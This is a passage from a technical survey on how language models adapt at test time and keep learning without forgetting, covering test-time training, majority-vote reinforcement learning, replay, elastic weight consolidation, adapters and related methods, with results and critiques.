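A model can also infer a false rule from the examples in its prompt. Suppose every cat in the prompt is a drawing and every dog is a photograph, but the test contains photographed cats and drawn dogs. In a similar test with coloured digits, two examples reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 89.6% to 49.0%, and eight examples brought it back only to 80.3%. On another dataset, however, GPT-4 did better with eight misleading examples than with none. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so current models may be harder to mislead.

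### Training on the examples

Test-time training updates the model's weights using the same few examples. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied it to ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle typically comes with two to seven solved examples.

Suppose a puzzle has three solved examples, A, B and C. The software first turns them into practice puzzles by hiding one answer at a time. The model sees A and B and has to solve C, then sees A and C and has to solve B, and so on. The software makes more practice puzzles, up to 250 in this study, by reordering the examples, rotating or mirroring the grids, and swapping colours. None of this requires the answer to the real question.

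The software then trains a low-rank adapter on the practice puzzles, using LoRA, as in the graph experiments. The adapter adds the product of two matrices to each original weight matrix $W$, which stays fixed:

$$W'=W+BA$$

A $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix $W$ contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ is $4{,}096\times16$ and $A$ is $16\times4{,}096$, so the adapter has $2\times4{,}096\times16=131{,}072$ weights, or about 0.8% as many. But $BA$ can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions.

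After training, the model solves several rotated and mirrored versions of the real puzzle. The software undoes the rotation or mirroring in each answer and submits the two most common answers as the model's two permitted attempts. It then discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original weights.

With this procedure, a model with 8 billion parameters went from solving 18.3% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles to solving 47.1%. Combining the method with another team's model and a system that writes programs raised the score to 61.9%, about the same as the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on puzzles that ARC's organizers kept back.

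The gain from 18.3% to 47.1% includes voting over several versions, so the new weights may not account for all of it. The puzzles also weren't entirely unfamiliar, because the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on synthetic puzzles of the same type. But the way they built the practice set clearly mattered. In tests with a smaller model, leaving out the rotations and other transformations reduced the number of solved puzzles by 55%. Training on each example separately, instead of hiding one and showing the others, reduced it by 38%.

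A second experiment compares prompting and training more directly. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% without examples and 50.5% with ten in the prompt. Training it on those ten as well raised the score to 57.8%. The largest gains, of 20 to 50 points, came on tasks with a regular structure, such as matching brackets, but accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that such problems need step-by-step work, which the models in this study didn't write out.

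*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, predicted that test-time training would become the main way language models improve on tasks outside their pretraining. That hasn't happened on ARC's own puzzles. General reasoning models now score far higher on a harder version of them, apparently without training on each puzzle.

The method is still useful for small models. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) varied how much two models, VARC (18 million parameters) and TRM (7 million), trained on other puzzles beforehand and how much they trained on each test puzzle's own examples. About 20 times as much training on the test puzzle improved the score in every comparison, by a median of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. Each result comes from a single run, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

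### Training without answers

Often there are questions but no solved examples. Training then needs some other signal, and most methods take it from the model itself. The obscure botanist from the discussion of semantic entropy illustrates the risk. Suppose she was born in Geneva, but the model gives her birthplace as Lyon with a probability of 70%, Geneva with 20% and Turin with 10%.

Tent, a method that other researchers published in 2021 for image classifiers, reduces the entropy of the model's predictions:

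$$\min_\theta\;-\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ runs over the possible answers, and $\theta$ is the set of weights that may change, which Tent limits to those that scale and shift values in the network's normalization layers. Lowering the entropy is reasonable if confident predictions are usually right. For the botanist, the entropy starts at 0.80. If training moves the probabilities to 90% for Lyon, 7% for Geneva and 3% for Turin, the entropy falls to 0.39, which improves the objective even though the model has become more certain of Lyon, the wrong city.

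Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, argue that minimizing entropy suits language models badly because it ignores how each token depends on the ones before it. Their alternative, TLM, trains the model to predict the question instead of the answer. It minimizes the perplexity of the question:

$$\min_\theta\;\text{perplexity}_\theta(x)$$

A model that trains on a stream of agricultural questions gets used to agricultural vocabulary, which may help it answer them. TLM updates only a low-rank adapter and concentrates on the questions with the highest perplexity. To explain why this could improve the answers, the researchers approximate the effect of one small update:

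$$\log p_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\approx\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\theta'$ is the weights after the update, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $y$ is now the correct answer. Each gradient is the direction to change the weights in to make the text more probable. If the gradients for the question and the correct answer point in roughly the same direction, learning the question makes the answer more probable too. Hu and colleagues found that this held in 98.75% of the batches they checked, each with 50 question-answer pairs.

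But an update can make the correct answer more probable while raising the probability of a wrong one by more. For example, it might raise Geneva from 20% to 22% and Lyon from 70% to 73%. This meets the condition, but the model is now more confident in the wrong answer. A misleading question such as "What did the botanist study in Lyon?" could have this effect, because training on it strengthens the association between her and Lyon, although the question doesn't say she was born there. The gradients can also agree on average across a batch but conflict on individual questions.

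Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, rewards agreement. The model answers the same question many times, the software takes the most common answer $y^*$ as correct, and training maximizes the expected reward:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(y,y^*)],\qquad r(y,y^*)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } y=y^*\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

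If ten answers about the botanist give Lyon seven times, Geneva twice and Turin once, the seven wrong Lyon answers each get a reward of 1 and the two correct Geneva answers get 0. Training therefore makes Lyon more common and even more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes checking answers with tools to break it.

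### Why agreement often works anyway

TTRL produced large gains on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. But its accuracy on the expert questions in GPQA fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. In other tests, single answers after training were more accurate than the original model's majority votes, so the model had learned to do more than repeat its initial answers.

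Zuo and colleagues partly attribute this to what they call lucky hits. On AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the majority answer, so they correctly receive no reward even if the majority answer is also wrong.

High reward accuracy can be misleading, though. Suppose two of ten answers say Lyon, seven name seven other wrong cities, and one gives the correct answer, Geneva. The rewards are 70% accurate because they are correct for the seven scattered answers, but training reinforces only Lyon. These accidentally correct rewards can slow the harm from a wrong majority answer, but they can't correct that answer.

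Taking more samples doesn't correct it either. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error. With few samples, the vote may not reflect which answer the model really favours. With many samples it will, but the favoured answer may be wrong. If there are only two possible answers and the samples are independent, the chance that the vote is correct is as follows:

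| Number of samples | Each sample is right 60% of the time | Each sample is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside information. Their method makes more cautious updates when the votes are split, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 settings. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly accepts an answer as correct only when agreement is strong. Both methods help with close votes, but neither would catch a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the correct answer to a complex problem is often not the most frequent one.

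Some of TTRL's gain may also come from better use of existing knowledge. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting its score. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest, and its answers were about a quarter as long. It may have learned to finish and present solutions that it could already find.

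### One pass or many

TTRL trains on the test questions repeatedly before its final answers are scored. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, object that real requests arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer. They think a fair test should allow only one pass, in which the system answers each question as it arrives and can learn only from earlier ones.

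That standard is sensible for a chatbot but would be too strict for a company with 10,000 documents to classify by Friday. The company has all the documents from the start, so the system can go over them several times.

The researchers' own method follows the single-pass rule and never changes the model's weights, so it also works with commercial models available only through an online service. The model answers the question, then rewords the question four ways and answers each version. For questions with one correct answer, the software treats the majority answer as right and picks the most confident response that agrees with it and the most confident one that doesn't. The model compares the two and writes one rule about what to do and one about what to avoid. The software stores these rules and adds the most relevant ones to later prompts.

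In one example, Henry and three friends share some pizzas equally. The first rule is to count everyone who gets a share, including Henry, and the second is to avoid dividing by only the number of friends.

The table compares methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how closely longer answers about geography, agriculture, medicine and finance match the wording of reference answers.

| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of four mathematics tests | Specialized subjects |
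|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.5% | 39.0% | 0.173 |
| Tent | 70.2% | 37.7% | 0.172 |
| TLM | 85.1% | 40.3% | 0.181 |
| Written rules | 87.5% | 44.9% | 0.219 |

Tent lost 12 points on school mathematics, which supports the warning about minimizing entropy. TLM gained about 5% on the specialized subjects, much less than the 20% or more that Hu and colleagues reported for domain knowledge, perhaps because the two studies tested it under different conditions. The comparison doesn't include TTRL.

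The specific rules contributed less to the mathematics result than the table suggests. When rules were chosen at random rather than for relevance, the GSM8K score was almost the same, at 87.4%. General advice, such as rereading the question, may account for much of the gain there. Relevance mattered more in finance, where choosing rules at random reduced the improvement by about a third.

The method also depends on a vote, so, like TTRL, it can reinforce a confident error. If most answers leave Henry out of the count, the model will write a rule that supports the mistake and apply it to later questions. A person can read and delete the rule, which is an advantage over changing the weights.

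### Signal, distance and cost

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen et al., 2026) lists signals a model can learn from during use, including its confidence, its consistency across versions of an input, and feedback from tools, environments or users. Of these, only the feedback can show that the model's most probable answer is wrong. Solved examples can also show this, so it is usually worth writing a few by hand before trying a method that learns only from questions without answers.

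A good signal doesn't help much if the task is too far from what the model knows. TTRL raised the smaller Qwen model's score by about 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems but by only 17 on the hardest. Labelled examples hardly helped GPT-4 with molecules. In experiments by Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, TRM's best score was 19.6% without training on other puzzles and 37.5% with it. VARC is a partial exception, since it reached 35.5% without any earlier training and 40.0% with it. But the software could make a thousand versions of each puzzle by changing its colours and rotating it, and few real tasks can be varied so easily.

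Costs differ enormously between methods:

| Method | What it needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | A few solved examples | A longer prompt |
| Test-time training, VARC and TRM | Solved examples and access to the weights | 1.5 to 3 minutes on one GPU per puzzle, or 22 to 30 with the larger budget |
| TTRL on AIME | All the questions in advance and access to the weights | About 5,100 sampled answers per question, plus training |
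| Written rules | A stream of related questions | Twice the waiting time, with at least seven calls to the model per question |

(The figure for TTRL assumes that each of its 80 training rounds samples 64 answers to every question.)

The number of questions per task can matter more than the time and compute that training takes. An ARC puzzle usually has one to three test grids, so half an hour of training produces very few answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, one adapter was used for about 240 questions. A company that processes thousands of invoices in an unusual layout could therefore justify training that wouldn't be worthwhile for someone with a single invoice.

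## Can a model keep adapting without forgetting?

Software can discard an adapter trained for one ARC puzzle or one stack of invoices when the job is done, but many changes in the world last longer. After a model's training data ends, governments change, companies rename their products, doctors start using new drugs and tax offices redesign their forms. Some of these changes only add something unfamiliar, such as a new word. Others are concept shifts. After an election, for example, the model's weights may still favour the old answer to "Who is the prime minister?"

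Continuing to train a model on new data often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at things it could do before. Many tasks depend on the same weights, but the training loss measures error only on the new data. If increasing a weight improves answers about medicine slightly but damages arithmetic badly, training will still increase it, because the new data contains no arithmetic. Old facts that resemble the new ones seem especially likely to be forgotten, as Kaplan and colleagues found with invented place names.

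Developers therefore usually freeze a model once it is in use. Niu and colleagues distinguish live updates, which improve the system while it is running, from pipelines that save data from use for later offline training. Offline training lets the developer test the new version before anyone relies on it. Users can't easily tell the two apart, so a product that gets better over time isn't evidence that its model learns from their conversations.

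### Rehearsing old tasks

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data, so the loss covers both. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested it on Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained the largest model to identify the stance Chinese texts take on a topic. They replayed examples from up to four older tasks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, everyday situations and yes-or-no questions about a text. They then measured accuracy on four other tasks not used in training.

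| Training data | Average change on the four other tasks |
|---|---|
| New task only | −4.34 points |
| New task and one old task | −3.99 points |
| New task and real examples of four old tasks | +0.86 points |
| New task and examples of the same four tasks written by the model | +1.07 points |

All four versions improved by nearly 28 points on the new task, so protecting against forgetting had almost no effect on how well they learned it. The method in the last row is the most useful in practice, because people who fine-tune someone else's model seldom have its original training data. It uses questions and answers written by a frozen copy of the model from before the update, so the model can rehearse only what it already knew, including its mistakes.

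However, the four other tasks were fairly similar to the replayed ones. One consists of arithmetic word problems, much like the school mathematics in the replay, and two test everyday reasoning. The result is good evidence that replay protects related abilities, but it provides little evidence about distant ones such as programming or translation.

Replay also takes up training time. When Cho and colleagues limited training to 256 examples and replaced 59 of them with replay examples that the model had answered itself, the largest loss on any other task shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68. But the gain on the new task, medical exam questions, also fell, from 1.17 points to 0.49. These figures are averages of only two runs.

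Average accuracy can hide what a model has forgotten. After one round of medical training without replay, the 4-billion-parameter model lost the correct answer to 3.56% of the questions in the other tasks and gained it on 3.61%, so its average hardly moved. Cho and colleagues therefore also report retention, the share of previously correct answers that stay correct. Retention can overstate forgetting, because a tiny change in the weights can flip a correct answer that was close to a guess, which doesn't mean the model has lost knowledge.

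With a larger set of medical questions, replaying all four old tasks instead of the better of two pairs raised retention by 3.0 to 4.4 points, depending on model size, and the largest model kept 96.0% of its correct answers. When the largest model was given the new task and picked two of the four old ones to replay, retention was 95.7%, compared with 92.9% for a random pair. The smaller models' picks were no better than chance.

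Some forgetting comes from poor training settings. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The table shows what happened when a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned the stance task without replay.

| Learning rate | Change on the new task | Retention on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 points | 97.0% |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 points | 94.7% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 points | 89.6% |
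| 0.000003 | +9.7 points | 82.2% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 points | 32.9% |

The lowest rate gave the largest gain and the least forgetting, so there was no trade-off here. (The dip in the second row may be an accident, because its two runs differed widely.) But the highest rate, which ruined this model, gave the larger model its gain of nearly 28 points on the same task, so a rate that is safe for one model may be useless or destructive for another.

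### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't replay old examples. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old tasks:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new data, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ before the update, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weight alters the model's output probabilities on the old tasks.

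Suppose two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1, and $\lambda=1$. Moving the important weight by 1 adds $\tfrac12\times10\times1^2=5$ to the loss, while moving the unimportant one by 1 adds only 0.05. If the new task's loss has a constant gradient of magnitude 1 with respect to each weight, the important weight stops after moving 0.1 and the unimportant one after moving 10.

EWC measures a weight's importance for small changes around its old value, but a weight that hardly matters there may matter a lot after a larger change, such as a move of 10. EWC also treats each weight separately. If the output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes nothing, but EWC penalizes both moves. Finally, a developer needs some data from the old tasks, or a good substitute, to measure the importances.

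### Adapters and notes

Another option is to freeze the original weights and train a separate low-rank adapter for each new task. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is active, it changes how the model processes every input, so old abilities can still suffer. A system with many adapters also has to choose between them, which is hard when an input is unfamiliar or combines two subjects. A question about liability for a new drug might need both the legal adapter and the medical one.

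Training only a small part of the model is not a reliable solution either, because it can prevent learning as well as forgetting. This happened when Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers.

The safest way to keep a model from forgetting what it has learned is to leave its weights unchanged and store new information outside it, in a searchable document collection or in the notes and code that agents save as they work. But the model still has to find the right information and be able to use it. The weaker coding agents, for example, gained little from a written guide to the programming language Brainfuck.

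### Training data that the model writes

Notes also take up room in the prompt whenever the model needs them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) instead presents SEAL, a method that trains a model to move new information into its own weights by writing its own training data.

The model reads a passage and lists several of its implications. The software trains a low-rank adapter on this list, then asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar lists in future, so it learns which kinds of lists are good to train on.

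With this training, accuracy on questions about the missing passages rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Training on the model's own lists also worked better than training on text written by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. In a second experiment, a model with a billion parameters chose the settings for test-time training on ARC puzzles, such as which rotations to apply and how fast to learn. Its choices led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. The 72.5% comes from only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that a model of this size could solve with good settings.

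The reward in SEAL depends only on the new passage or puzzle, so an edit that teaches the passage well but erases something else gets the same reward as one that does no damage. *STABLE* (2025) makes this criticism of SEAL, warning that successive edits can overwrite what the model learned earlier. It adds a gate that tests each proposed edit for forgetting, then accepts, weakens or rejects it. The gate can catch only the damage that its tests cover, a limitation it shares with replay.

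### One shift after another

SEAL has correct answers to learn from during reinforcement learning. But when a self-driving car drives through fog, then rain, then darkness, nobody labels its camera images or tells the model when conditions change. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for this situation. The model receives each batch of images once, has to respond immediately and keeps its updated weights for the next batch. It usually has no access to its original training data, which rules out ordinary replay.

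Over a long stream of inputs, a model that keeps adapting increasingly forgets what it knew before deployment and learns from its own mistakes. Tent, the method that makes a model more confident in its predictions, was tested on small pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, one after another. An unadapted model misclassified 43.5% of the pictures. With Tent, the error rate was 20.7% over one round, but it could exceed 50% when the same sequence was repeated ten times without a reset, which is worse than not adapting. This happened even though Tent updates less than 1% of the model's weights.

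One remedy is to keep restoring random weights to their original values. After each update, the software draws a 0 or a 1 for every weight and computes

$$\theta_i\leftarrow m_i\,\theta_i^{S}+(1-m_i)\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i^{S}$ is the original value and $m_i$ is 1 with a small probability. CoTTA, which introduced this approach in 2022, also keeps a slowly changing copy of the model to provide steadier training targets. Maharana and colleagues report that CoTTA's performance stayed consistent over repeated rounds.

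The restoration that keeps the model stable also erases what it learned while adapting. If each update restores 1% of the weights, about 37% of them have never been restored after 100 updates, and fewer than 1% after 500. By then, almost everything the model learned from the fog is gone, whether or not it was useful. A related method, PETAL, restores only weights with low Fisher information, a measure of their importance. But it calculates this measure from the model's own predictions, without labels, and those predictions become less reliable as the images become stranger.

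The gains on realistic driving scenes are also modest. Over ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow, an unadapted model scored 56.7% on a measure of how well it outlined objects and surfaces. CoTTA scored 59.3%, and the best method in the comparison scored 62.2%. Tent did worse than the unadapted model, at 54.2%, which Maharana and colleagues attribute to a mismatch with the model's normalization layers.

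For very large models, adapters are an obvious way to reduce the computation such updates require, but Maharana and colleagues list adapter drift over time as an open problem. An adapter that keeps changing may gradually lose its usefulness, even though the model's frozen weights do not change. It is also unclear whether each kind of shift needs its own adapter, or how to combine several. Separate adapters would help with recurring conditions such as snow, because a system that recognized the snow could reuse last winter's adapter instead of learning from scratch.

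Existing tests can't settle these questions. Most include at most a few dozen shifts, but a system in use for years might encounter thousands. The standard sequence also presents the kinds of image damage in a fixed order, with the same number of images for each, and the methods that researchers have tested on irregular sequences generally do worse on them. For language models, this kind of adaptation is largely unexplored. Test-time reinforcement learning, for example, has mostly been used to train on one fixed set of problems, rather than on mathematics one day and programming the next.

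### Correcting a story while writing it

In *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (March 2026), Shen, Ying and colleagues adapted a language model in the middle of a story. Qwen3-4B wrote four-segment continuations of 300 opening lines that tend to lead to toxic or biased text. After every segment, three classifiers scored the text for toxicity. If their average score was above a threshold, the software briefly trained a low-rank adapter on harmless text before the model wrote the next segment.

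The method uses the Fisher information from EWC, but to set the size of each step instead of a penalty:

$$\phi_i\leftarrow\phi_i-\alpha\,\frac{g_i}{F_i+\epsilon}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a weight in the adapter, $g_i$ is its gradient, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the Fisher information is called preconditioning. If two weights have equal gradients but importances of 10 and 0.1, the less important one moves about 100 times as far. The researchers calculate $F_i$ once in advance on ordinary text, because a few updates in the middle of a story aren't enough to estimate it.

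The table gives the main results, and lower is better in every column. Perplexity is computed with GPT-2, not with the model that wrote the text. In the self-correction system, a model reviews its own writing.

| Method | Bias score | Perplexity | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.452 | 13.5 | – |
| Ordinary gradient steps | 0.460 | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| Preconditioned steps | 0.443 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
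| Preconditioned steps, other settings | 0.437 | 13.9 | 0.4 |
| Self-correction | 0.437 | 22.1 | – |

The reductions in bias are too small to be convincing. The scores of individual stories varied by about 0.18 around the mean, so with 300 stories, chance could plausibly produce a difference of 0.01. Lowering the threshold so that the model adapted after 87% of segments, instead of 26%, gave a score of 0.456, slightly worse than no adaptation. Human raters judged 20 stories from each of three systems and found two biased stories from the system with preconditioned adaptation, three from the one with self-correction and three from the one with neither.

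The speed advantage is large, but preconditioning can't be the direct cause, because it adds a calculation to each step. Smaller training batches may explain part of the advantage.

Shen and colleagues say that the method prevents catastrophic forgetting. Across stories this is trivially true, because the software resets the adapter before each new prompt, which erases anything the model has learned along with any damage. Within a story, they checked the model's other abilities only with perplexity and a fluency score calculated from it. They didn't test whether the adapted model could still answer factual questions or do arithmetic.

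### Retention and the next shift

A frozen model has perfect retention, so a high score for retention can't by itself show that a model has become better at handling unfamiliar inputs. Three invented models make the difference clear:

| Model | Old tasks | Tasks met since deployment | A new kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Learns each task separately | 80% | 90% | 50% |
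| Learns something general | 80% | 90% | 65% |

If none of the three has lost an old answer, all three would score the same on a test of retention. Adding the recent tasks would still not separate the last two, which differ only in the final column. Repeating the same 15 kinds of image damage for ten rounds doesn't provide results for that column, because the model has already seen all of them after the first round. The four other tasks in the replay experiments don't either, because they measure abilities the model had before the update.

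A direct test would let a model adapt to a long series of shifts, stop all updates, and then compare it with the original model on a shift new to both. A second test would allow updates again and count how many examples each model needs to adapt. SEAL comes closest to the second test, because the model was trained to choose its own training settings on 11 puzzles and then chose them for eight others. Its gain on those eight suggests that a model can get better at adapting, but the experiment adapted the model afresh for each puzzle. It is still unknown whether that skill survives a long series of lasting updates.
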